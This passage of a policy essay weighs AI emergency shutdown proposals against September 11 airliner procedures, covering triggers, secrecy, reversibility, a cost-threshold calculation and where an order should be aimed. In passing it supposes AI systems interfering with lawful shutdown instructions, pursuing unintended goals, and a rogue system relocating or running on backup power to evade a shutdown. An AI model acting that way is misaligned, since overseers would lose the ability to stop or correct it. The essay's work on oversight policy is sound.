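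The secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred". The definition of an incident is broad enough to include an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An order could therefore come before anybody was hurt, but not on the basis of a warning alone.

A better rule for emergencies might let a duty officer order a short pause and consult within a few hours. That would copy the American arrangement for airliners, but a pause is much easier to undo than a shoot-down. Giving the same officer power to disconnect a service that millions of people use would be harder to justify.

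Delegating the decision to companies also creates a conflict of interest. Their staff know the system best and can act first, but their employer may lose customers and face lawsuits if they shut it down. General Arnold had no commercial reason to keep an airliner flying. Under the British proposal, companies would instead act on orders, and Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems* reports that operators would get advance notice and a clear justification first.

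### How much should be secret

An attacker using AI could exploit a published threshold, just as Rumsfeld feared hijackers would exploit the rules for airliners. The federal bill still publishes its main thresholds, such as ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Publishing the rules for acting against AI threats seems right, because private companies would have to obey the orders and need to prepare for them. NORAD can train its pilots under secret rules, but a government cannot easily train every cloud provider and utility that way. The details of particular monitoring systems could still stay secret.

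The proposals may be too vague as well as too open. Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* also asks whether anyone has tested the procedure. The shoot-down procedure was untested on September 11, which supports that concern.

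### Bystanders and measures that can be undone

Shooting down an airliner kills everyone aboard, whereas a company can restart an AI agent it has paused. The closest September 11 parallel to pausing an agent may therefore be Sliney's order to land every aircraft. That order disrupted far more people's lives than a shoot-down would have, but the airlines could fly again afterward.

How sure anyone needs to be before shutting down an AI system depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a shutdown does harm c whether or not the alarm is real, an attack would do harm L, and the shutdown has probability q of stopping a real attack. Shutting the system down lowers the expected harm only if the probability of an attack is greater than c/(q × L).

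Take an attack that would cause $100 million in damage. The other figures are assumptions.

| Measure | Cost | Chance of stopping the attack | Probability of attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | $1 million | 100% | 1% |
| Shut down a widely used service | $50 million | 100% | 50% |
| The same | $50 million | 50% | 100% |

The first threshold is low enough to justify OpenAI's rule that staff must pause an agent unless they can show the alarm is false. A similar rule for airliners, with pilots firing unless someone called them off, would be indefensible. In the last case, the shutdown would be barely justified even if an attack were certain.

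Shutting down an AI service could cause more than financial harm. McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt organizations' daily work around the world, and that some effects could be permanent if a hospital depended on the service. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), goes further and argues that the switch itself would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That objection is too sweeping if applied to pausing one agent, but it is a serious concern about disconnecting a service that hospitals or power companies rely on.

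The federal bill partly addresses this. When the government writes the rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether operators could move to a backup system or an earlier version. A company under an order must preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so it can restore the system later.

Germany's ban on sacrificing innocent people would not prevent most shutdowns, which would cause financial loss and inconvenience rather than deaths. A power cut that officials knew would kill hospital patients is a much harder case, which the 2006 ruling does not settle.

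A shutdown that is technically easy to reverse may also take a long time to reverse legally. Under the federal bill, a company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can then go to a federal appeals court.

### An attacker with no known position or speed

An airliner is in one place, and its speed and fuel limit where it can go, so officials can estimate how long they have. They can't make a similar estimate for AI attacks in general, because an attack could last seconds or weeks.

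Officials may not know where to direct an order either. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites where a rogue system could run to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where companies build such systems. Some may be abroad, where an American order has no force. Even if officials find the right site, it may keep running after a power cut, as data centers did in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection and switched to backup power. If a system could move elsewhere before officials found it and issued an order, cutting the power would probably achieve little.

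OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" to handle attacks that are too fast for people to respond to. This goes further than delegating the decision to a general, because a program would act before any person had decided. Automatic shutdown is reasonable for briefly pausing the company's own agents, since staff can review the pause afterward, but it is much riskier for a hospital's systems or a national network.

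Legislators would therefore need to decide in advance which measures a program may take alone, how long they may last and which ones need a person's approval. The graduated steps in Germany's 2005 law are a partial model, although the law's later history shows that a fixed procedure can become too slow to use.
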